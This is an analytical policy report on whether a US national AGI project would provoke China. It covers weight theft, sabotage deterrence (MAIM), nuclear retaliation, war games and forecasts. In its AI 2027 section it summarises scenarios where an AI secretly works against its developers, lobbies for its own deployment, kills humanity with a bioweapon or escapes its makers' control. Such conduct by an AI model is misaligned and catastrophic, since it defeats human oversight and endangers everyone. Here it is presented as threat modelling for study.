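Fear of a Chinese project predates any good evidence of one. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. The claim didn't lead to an American national project, but it followed the pattern of 1939, when scientists urged a government to act on a rival's program they couldn't see.

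Triolo describes similar misreadings on both sides in The Cairo Review. Some American analysts regard Chinese labs as already nationalized. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles limit a strategic technology. They can also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons. If Beijing assumes those companies are already closely tied to the government, it may take such comparisons as signs of official intent.

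Even American safety measures can look hostile from China. The more dangerous American labs say AI is, the stronger the case for denying it to China, so Chinese officials may suspect that safety is an excuse for containment. American policy has sometimes encouraged that suspicion. For example, the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which made cooperation harder, according to The Wire China.

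American talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favor caution. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. An American researcher told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer had complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules at home. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the dilemma can work inside a government, where a rival's rhetoric can help officials who want to race win arguments against those who don't.

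Chinese reactions aren't always alarmed. When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the decision, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name as a distraction from AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector. Someone who thinks American AI is overrated has little reason to demand a Chinese project to match it.

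### Is the rivalry already too hard for a merger to matter?

A supporter of a national project can answer that American policy has already provoked China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo describes how American chip controls spread to more products and companies after 2022, and how China had retaliated by 2025 with bans on critical mineral exports. He also thinks Beijing knows that many in Washington expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders already regard OpenAI and Anthropic as arms of the American state, they would learn little from a formal merger.

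The argument has some force, since chip controls hurt Chinese labs directly and a merger wouldn't. But the rivalry has limits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government wouldn't do if it believed it was in a race for survival.

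If Beijing already feared the worst, it should have started a national project by now. It hasn't, probably for one of two reasons. It may not yet be worried enough, in which case an American merger could prompt it to start one. Or it may think that merging its labs would ruin them, as Triolo suggests, in which case an American merger wouldn't persuade it to merge its own. Beijing could still respond by sending more chips to its best labs and stopping them from publishing their models.

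The second kind of response would leave several Chinese labs competing with one American project, but it would still intensify the contest between the two states. China could take the first steps quickly, because its officials already help allocate computing power and could favor one lab without merging it with the others.

The scale of Beijing's response would probably depend more on what the American project did than on the merger. Stalin kept the Soviet atomic program small until he saw what the bomb could do. An American project that broke into Chinese military networks would give Beijing a similar reason to concentrate its efforts. Hiding the results would not necessarily reassure Beijing, because Chinese leaders would have to guess what the project had achieved, as American scientists once had to guess about Germany's bomb program.

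## Could the trailing state copy or stop the leader?

China could probably copy some of what a guarded American project achieved, and could delay the project if copying failed. Both responses get harder as takeoff gets faster. Even if both failed, China's nuclear weapons might still prevent the United States from dominating it.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any state that races to superintelligence. If its rival successfully spies on the project, the state loses its lead. If the spying fails, the rival expects to be at the leader's mercy and has reason to attack before the project is finished.

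They consider three reasons the rival might not try to stop the leader and find none convincing. The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have little reason to race. The leader might hide its progress, but electricity use, chip purchases and staff movements would reveal a project this big. Or the rival might hold off because it still expects to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

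The dilemma leaves out some cases. Spies might learn how far ahead the project was without getting anything useful to copy. That could be the most dangerous result, since Beijing would know it was losing and couldn't catch up. Or China might not want to attack at all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and try to make better use of the technology.

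### Three ways to copy

| Method | What the follower gets | What it still needs | Effect of a secretive national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | A working copy of the model | Chips to run it and engineers to improve it | Harder, if security improves |
| Stealing research secrets | Methods for building such a model | Chips, data and time for training | Harder, but the staff still know the secrets |
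| Distillation | A model that imitates some of the leader's abilities | A good model of its own and many of the leader's answers | Almost impossible if outsiders can't use the model |

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are small enough to steal. Two trillion of them, at one byte each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Labs can slow a remote thief by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. At one megabit per second, sending out the weights would take about six months. This limit wouldn't stop an employee with access to the machines.

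Public evidence of stolen weights is thin. Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They report that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading models, and they conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't check the anonymous interviews, but other researchers also think the labs are vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale and doubt that quick fixes could get them to level four. Only level five withstands a determined effort by the most capable states.

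The theft of research secrets is better documented. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. A researcher can also pass on some secrets without taking files, by remembering that a method worked and explaining it to a new employer.

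Distillation is the most accessible of the three methods, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude. These are accusations by competitors, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

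Occasional theft wouldn't necessarily bring China closer than it is now. If China stole the newest American weights every six months and needed a month to put them to use, its best stolen model would be one to seven months old, roughly the gap most tests already show. In a fast takeoff, however, even a lag that short could equal years of progress at the ordinary pace.

Stealing the first model able to automate AI research could matter far more than any other theft. If China stole it, China could begin its own takeoff within weeks, however far behind it had been. The United States would still have more chips for running copies of the model, so China might fall behind again, but more slowly than if it had to develop the model itself.

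### What the atomic spies achieved

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, despite the Manhattan Project's fences, censored mail and false names for leading scientists. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, so pooling the two countries' work helped let a spy in. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, approached the Soviets independently. The Soviets could compare the two men's reports and be more confident that neither was a trick.

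The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage saved it roughly two or three years. But the test came four years after the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American bomb, mainly because they still had to produce the plutonium.

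A stolen AI model would be useful much sooner than the stolen 1945 bomb design was, because China already has the chips to run it. It would also lose its value much sooner. The bomb design was still worth copying four years later, but a four-year-old model would be far out of date even at the ordinary pace of AI progress.

### One guarded project or several labs?

Merging five labs into one project could reduce the risk of theft by leaving thieves with one target instead of five. Suppose each lab has a 30% chance of losing its best model and secrets in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses them is 83%. A merged project might have much better security but also attract the full attention of Chinese intelligence. If its risk were 40%, merging would roughly halve the chance of a theft.

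A theft from the merged project would be worse, however, because the thief could get the discoveries of all five labs. If the labs' secrets were all different, the thief would on average get 30% of them from the separate labs and 40% from the merged project. If the secrets were all the same, one successful theft would reveal everything whether or not the labs had merged, and merging would be much safer. The top American labs' secrets probably overlap a lot, which favors merging.

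But the government could make the separate labs more secure instead. If it cut each lab's annual risk from 30% to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 41%, about the same as for the merged project. This form of soft nationalization would leave competition intact.

Companies may need such pressure. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he suspected the company's leaders expected little punishment for poor security and feared falling behind if they improved it. A state project would have less reason to neglect security. But governments also lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Harris and Harris also warn that American data centers rely on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices. A merger wouldn't end that reliance, and they say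 replacing the suppliers would take years.

Merging the leading labs into one project may protect against copying but make the leader easier to stop. A thief needs to break into only one leading lab, while a saboteur who wants to stop American progress has to disable them all. If an attack on each of five labs had a 50% chance of success, the chance of stopping all five would be about 3%. For a single project at one site, it would be 50%. The project could spread its chips over many sites, but its staff and software would still depend on one organization. Katzke and Futerman note that the strictest security measures would probably concentrate the work further, making a single attack more damaging.

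### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state expects rivals to disable any project that threatens them, so it doesn't start one.

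They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

1. Spying on a project's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider attacks, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this situation. They think an American Manhattan Project for AI, built in the desert, would be especially dangerous because satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

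MAIM can deter only if three conditions hold. Each state must be able to see what the other is doing, through spying or agreed inspections. Data centers must remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet missile defenses. They also want data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, each state must believe the other would carry out its threats.

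Critics doubt all three. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that even a good count of a rival's chips and data centers probably wouldn't show how close the rival was to building a dangerous system.

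Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a specific red line against AI systems developing their successors without human researchers. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, while a state could automate its AI research inside an ordinary-looking data center, and its rival might learn of it late or suspect it when it wasn't happening.

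Critics of the second condition object that disabling a large AI program would be hard. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong when several labs compete but weaker when they have merged into a single project.

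Sabotage can help the trailing state even if it only causes a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A similar setback of seven months to the American project would erase a seven-month American lead, unless Washington delayed China's project by as much in return.

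The third condition is in doubt because the victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American dominance to a risk of nuclear war. Some of Mazarr's colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state anyway, since a state whose project is sabotaged ends up no worse off than one that gave it up.

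Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping projects in advance, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who was responsible. They also say MAIM would be worthwhile even if it failed to prevent a race, because a state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection. Mueller argues that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even with poor odds, which partly supports their case.

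That makes covert sabotage likely, but it doesn't make MAIM stable. A state might mistake sabotage for a software fault and learn nothing about its rival's red lines, or mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate without cause. Mazarr fears a hair-trigger standoff in which both governments grow more suspicious as they study ambiguous evidence.

Mazarr would rather have both states promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and make their data centers hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and his colleagues want data centers exposed so that neither state can safely bid for dominance, while the RAND researchers want them protected so that neither is tempted to attack. Which approach is safer depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves.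 If it improves gradually, as Mazarr expects, no single project is worth a war and protection is safer. If one project could suddenly leap ahead, protecting it would alarm everyone else.

### Would China go to war over it?

Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined three scenarios in which a state might attack to stop a shift in power. It concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

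The leader may be more likely to attack than the trailing state, even though the trailing state has more to fear. The trailing state would have to attack a stronger opponent on uncertain evidence, and could end up in the war it wanted to avoid. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might think it could win with few losses. So a successful American project might be the attacker. Harris and Harris want such a project to disrupt similar efforts by adversaries from the start.

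Past attacks on nuclear programs support some of this caution. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its weapons research. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. Attacking American data centers would be far riskier than either, because the United States has a large nuclear arsenal.

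However, Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. If Chinese leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might decide that a limited attack was the smaller risk.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A state with a second-strike capability can deter a nuclear attack because enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat that capability: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that leaders need to launch them, or shoot down nearly every missile.

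James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI could do any of these reliably. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and that nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 300 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each. On average, three will survive, and if the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance against each.

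*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, notes that China could still do enormous damage to the United States if only 5% of its nuclear arsenal survived. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5% would be about 30.

The defender can also respond with simple measures, such as building decoy launchers, hanging nets over roads and disconnecting its nuclear systems from outside networks. Submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are noisy. Fearon thinks that if missile defenses became nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities. He considers AI unlikely to overcome all of these measures unless it gives its owner something like mind control.

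However, governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI could search them for mobile missile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI might make submarines visible, create much better missile defenses or invent weapons that nobody has thought of. An AI far better than people at research might also find weaknesses in decoys and isolated networks that their designers missed. Fearon's argument is more convincing for AI that improves existing weapons than for superintelligence, whose methods nobody can predict.

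The attacker would still need to trust those methods. Lalwani imagines an AI telling the president that it has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to bet millions of lives on a claim that no human could fully check. A leader unwilling to take that bet would have no safe way to use the capability, even though it might offer a decisive advantage.

Even a very large AI lead could leave two powers unless the leader had a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk. The United States might outbid China over a minor dispute, but probably not over the survival of the Chinese government. China would be poorer and have less influence, but it could still check American power where it mattered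 most to Beijing, so the outcome would not be unipolar by this report's definition.

### Less time to respond

A faster takeoff leaves the follower less time to copy the leader, attack it, or protect its own nuclear weapons. The times below are rough judgments that assume the follower starts responding only when it notices the leader's takeoff.

| Response | Time needed | Three-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
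|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights through spies already in place | Days to weeks | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Place new spies or break into a well-guarded network | Months to years | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible |
| Distill a public model | One to several months | Barely possible | Possible | Possible |
| Prepare a major cyberattack | Months to years | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible |
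| Fire missiles at data centers | Days after a decision | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Add decoys and isolate nuclear networks | Weeks to months | Partly possible | Possible | Possible |
| Build new missile submarines | Five years or more | Impossible | Impossible | Barely possible |

If a takeoff lasts three months and China has no spies or cyberattack ready, missiles are among its few remaining responses. A government that expected a fast takeoff would therefore want its spies and sabotage tools in place years earlier, and an American intelligence agency that discovered them might conclude an attack was coming.

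One critic of MAIM argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for any rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Eli Lifland's median estimate of two years supports them, but a rival would not have the whole takeoff in which to respond. If China needed six months to notice a one-year takeoff and three more to agree on a response, it would have only three months left to carry it out.

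In Winter-Levy's account, the nuclear danger depends on how quickly AI becomes military power compared with how quickly other states adapt. China would see the United States filling the Pacific with new sensors or building thousands of missile interceptors, and could respond. But if the United States used AI to analyze pictures it already had, Chinese commanders might not know that their launchers had become easier to find. The United States could gain that kind of advantage during a short takeoff because it would not need new factories.

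Most military advantages would take longer to develop than a cyberattack. The United States would have to design weapons, build them, train people or machines to use them and decide whether to trust them. If its AI finished a takeoff three months before China's, the United States might have time to launch a cyberattack on China's data centers, but hardly enough to build a national missile defense. To turn such a short lead into lasting dominance, it would probably have to stop the Chinese project before it caught up.

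## What do war games and forecasts suggest?

In a war game, people play rival leaders and a referee decides what their moves achieve. In the best-documented war game about AI, the players usually form an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often attacks the other. These results fit a rivalry between two powers better than dominance by one, but they are weak evidence because whoever writes the rules decides much of what can happen.

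### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The hosts included universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

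Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it can invent, and divides its research effort among the technologies it wants. It can keep these choices secret. Once every team has committed to its choices, the referee determines the results using dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power. The most advanced technology is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

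States usually competed through their companies, by funding them or buying from them. In "a large minority" of games, states competed directly, which often required nationalization. These cases included public-private partnerships as well as full takeovers. There is no exact count, and the referees filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

In the war games, governments tended to take over AI companies late. China often nationalized its company outright, while the United States more often formed a partnership in which the government protected the company but the company kept the final say over deployment. This difference came partly from the rules. When the American team tried to nationalize a company, the referee made it pass extra tests representing opposition in Congress or a lawsuit, whereas referees treated nationalization in China as acceptable.

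The blocs usually formed before any takeover. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most turns planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to. The American government's players spent the early turns trying to win over American companies, which cooperated less reliably and often acted without the government's knowledge. If real governments and companies behaved this way, a takeover would formalize an existing rivalry between two states.

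### How often the losing side attacked

In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting transformative AI. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about war as a result. In their RAND study of preventive attack, however, Burdette and Demelash judged war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. The game format may explain part of the disagreement. Players risk nothing by starting a war, and if they attack in the last turn, the game ends before they face the consequences. A real government would have to face them. Still, the attacks in the games show that informed people can convince themselves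 to use force when they think a rival is about to win permanently.

The war games seldom ended with one side dominant. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn, so more than one power remained. In rare cases, a team gained enough of an advantage in cyber power to win before anyone had transformative AI.

The games also give reason to doubt that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the referees offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. The teams' formal victory conditions gave them a reason to hurry, but real companies and governments have strong reasons to hurry too.

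### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's exercises, players act as advisers to the American president. Each session lasts about two hours and begins with a crisis. Girven, who described the program, said its aim was "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario that tests how Americans might respond to a Chinese national project. The players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government that it has built what it considers AGI and asks for direct support.

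Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw a case for giving labs access to classified data. These measures would speed up American AI without merging the labs. The exercise supports the idea that a national project in one country provokes a response in the other, but that response need not be a second national project.

Players' beliefs about AGI strongly affected their choices. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even one that cut short the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. This may be the most useful result from any of the games, because the players faced the same crisis under the same rules and still disagreed.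 It suggests that officials' beliefs about a decisive advantage could matter as much as whether one exists.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios that explore who would gain from AGI. In one, "Cold War 2", decentralized development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. That is close to the argument for pooling American labs, but a scenario can only illustrate the argument because its writers choose the outcome.

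### Who merges first in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), draws on about 25 war games run by the AI Futures Project and on comments from more than 100 people. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, through an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, China merges its labs more than a year before the United States does.

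| Date in the scenario | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | The government begins merging its labs around DeepCent, which is about six months behind. China has 12% of the world's AI computing power. | Private companies compete, with OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of the others. |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. | The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but only tightens its security. |
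| August 2027 | DeepCent controls nearly all of China's share, now 10%, and is two months behind. | OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power, and all American companies together have 70%. |
| November 2027, in one ending | DeepCent is catching up. | The president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. |

In the scenario, officials expect in August 2027 that giving OpenBrain the other companies' data centers would raise its share of computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain would then have five times as much computing power as DeepCent, up from twice as much. If computing power were otherwise growing fourfold a year, the 2.5-fold jump would equal about eight months of growth, four times the American lead. The November measure, which closes five projects and pools their chips, is described in the scenario as a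 form of soft nationalization, but it is much closer to a national project.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best AI is working against them. The two endings diverge in October, after a whistleblower leaks the findings. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to slow down, with China only two months behind.

- In the race ending, the United States carries on and gives the AI a growing role in the government and the armed forces. The AI uses the race with China as an argument for deploying it more widely. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon, so neither state wins.
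- In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 for caution. OpenBrain replaces its best AI with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and the merger protects its lead while it does so. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is beyond its makers' control, but it is weaker than the American one and accepts a deal for resources in deep space.

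The slowdown ending comes close to a unipolar outcome, and it depends on a late merger that allows more time for safety, much as Aschenbrenner hoped. But it doesn't test his plan, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one, then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either course. In their summary of *AI 2027*, they conclude that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or the trailing state effectively surrendering.

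Another of the project's games shows how much the starting point matters. In that game, the Chinese government was unusually competent and considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. But play began only about nine months before superintelligence, and the United States had far more computing power. China had little to offer an American side that didn't want to slow down, and the AIs took over. Starting the game three years earlier would have given China time to build more data centers or find allies.

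### What has changed since AI 2027

The scenario's dates were always earlier than its authors' central estimates. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers at much lower cost, was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their forecasting model, which moved its median a year and a half later. That November they added a note to correct the impression that they knew AGI would arrive in 2027.

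The length of the takeoff matters more than its date for the balance between the two countries, and a slower takeoff makes a bipolar rivalry more likely. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, in December. Lifland's more recent median for roughly the same interval is two years. If the leader had a two-month lead, it would be 22% of the way through a nine-month takeoff when the follower started, but only 8% of the way through a two-year one.

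In the scenario, Beijing starts merging its labs by mid-2026, but it is not known to have done so. The leading American companies are also much closer together than the scenario assumed, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google nearly tied. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario developed with help from the AI Futures Project, instead opens 2027 with a four-way race.

The scenario was closer on China's computing power. Estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk together imply that China had about 14% of the world total at the end of 2025, near the scenario's 12%. But OpenAI had only about 9%, and the five big American labs had about 31% combined. Unless chips become much more concentrated by August 2027, merging those five labs would produce a smaller project than the scenario describes.

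### Forecasts of nationalization

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains the most detailed forecast, which comes from a workshop of forecasters and policy experts. Participants estimated how likely a project led by the US government was to be the first to build and acquire an advanced system the paper labels "AIR-10", assuming that the first such system would appear in the United States by 2035.

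The average answer was 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval running from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalized private company | 4% |
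| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

A merger of the leading labs would most resemble the consortium. A government could instead hire one contractor, or force one company to follow its orders, while the other companies kept competing. The forecast therefore implies a probability well below 34%, perhaps about 14%, for a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes.

In *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast was a 12% chance that the group would belong to a nationalized organization, based on 69 forecasters around the end of 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with the workshop's 34% because the questions differ. The workshop gave only 8% to a government laboratory or a nationalized company, the two forms that best fit the Metaculus wording. The Metaculus question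 also covered every country, including China.

Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, gave much higher odds. In about mid-2025, the market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* put the chance of "soft nationalization" by January 1, 2030 at 64% for a frontier AI firm not listed by name, and the chance of "hard nationalization" at 39%. A category covering any unlisted firm is easier to satisfy than a question about the first AGI, and play money gives people little reason to correct inaccurate odds.

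The Metaculus and Manifold figures predate June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. This should raise forecasts of government control over releases, but it is weaker evidence about mergers, since the government forced the withdrawal without one. There seems to be no comparable public forecast of whether China will merge its labs or how large the American lead will be.

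### Why agreement among games proves little

Intelligence Rising and *AI 2027* both predict that China will consolidate more easily than the United States, that spies will steal important secrets, and that the trailing state will consider force. But their designers belong to the same small field and read the same papers, so they could easily share the same mistakes. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are also not independent observations, because the same three people designed the game, refereed it and interpreted the results.

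Both also assume fast progress. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise the players, but later found that real progress had been closer to the game than to their forecasts. A game that reaches transformative AI in a few turns leaves little time for the slow spread of technology that Jeffrey Ding considers decisive.

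The choice of players most affects how the games portray China. About half the Intelligence Rising games took place in Britain, and most players came from Europe or the United States. Many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. When they played China as quick to nationalize and careful about safety, they showed what Western AI specialists expect of Beijing. Paul Triolo's account of Chinese officials who fear ruining their own labs is better evidence of how quickly China would nationalize.

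Researchers could design a better experiment by running the same game many times, randomly assigning groups to versions with and without an American merger, and varying the length of the takeoff. If players representing China started a national project much more often after a merger, that would at least separate the effect of the merger from the effect of the rules. The results would be more convincing if former Chinese officials played China. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on the related question of when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

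## Can two states agree more easily than many labs?

If two governments each ran a single AI project, each could halt its own work more easily than if it had to stop several private labs. But they would probably find it harder to trust each other, because outsiders can't easily inspect a guarded military project. The US and China have begun to discuss AI, but not yet a limit on how fast either develops it.

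### What a merger changes

The simplest argument for consolidation is that fewer parties would have to keep an agreement. If ten labs each have an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. With two projects, it is about 90%.

However, governments, not labs, would sign a treaty, so there would be two parties whether or not the labs had merged. Private ownership also doesn't rule out inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, including American ones.

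Each government could keep its promise more easily if it merged its labs into one national project. A president who wanted to halt five private labs would probably need a new law, and the companies could sue. The president could halt a national project by ordering its director to stop, and no team would lose customers by obeying.

The same authority makes cheating easier. A president could secretly restart the project with another order, and its vetted, closely watched staff would find it hard to warn anyone. A government that wanted to cheat through five private labs would need the cooperation of executives, investors and thousands of employees, any of whom might talk. China might therefore trust an American promise more if it bound several private companies rather than a single government project.

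The purpose of a national project could also make agreement harder. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's 2024 hope that military superiority for democracies could lead to an "eternal 1991", meaning lasting dominance like that of the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. Leaders with that aim could hardly offer China equality.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that two states could restrain each other, because racing to superintelligence is so dangerous for both. In their model, each state either holds back or races:

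| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Their table lists the unequal outcomes as (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. That contradicts their argument, so the version above follows their text instead of the table.

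If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma because each state wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

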